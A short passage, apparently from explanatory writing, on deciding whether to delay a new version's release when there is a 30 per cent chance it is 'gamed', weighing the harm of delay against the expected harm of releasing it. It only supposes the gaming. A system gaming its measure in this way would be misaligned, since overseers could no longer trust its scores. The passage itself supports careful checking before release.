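When a team has to decide whether to release a new version before it knows which measure is right, it can compare the harm of waiting with the harm of being wrong. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the new version is gamed, and an investigation would settle the question, delaying the release is worthwhile as long as the delay does less than 30 per cent of the harm that releasing a gamed version would do.
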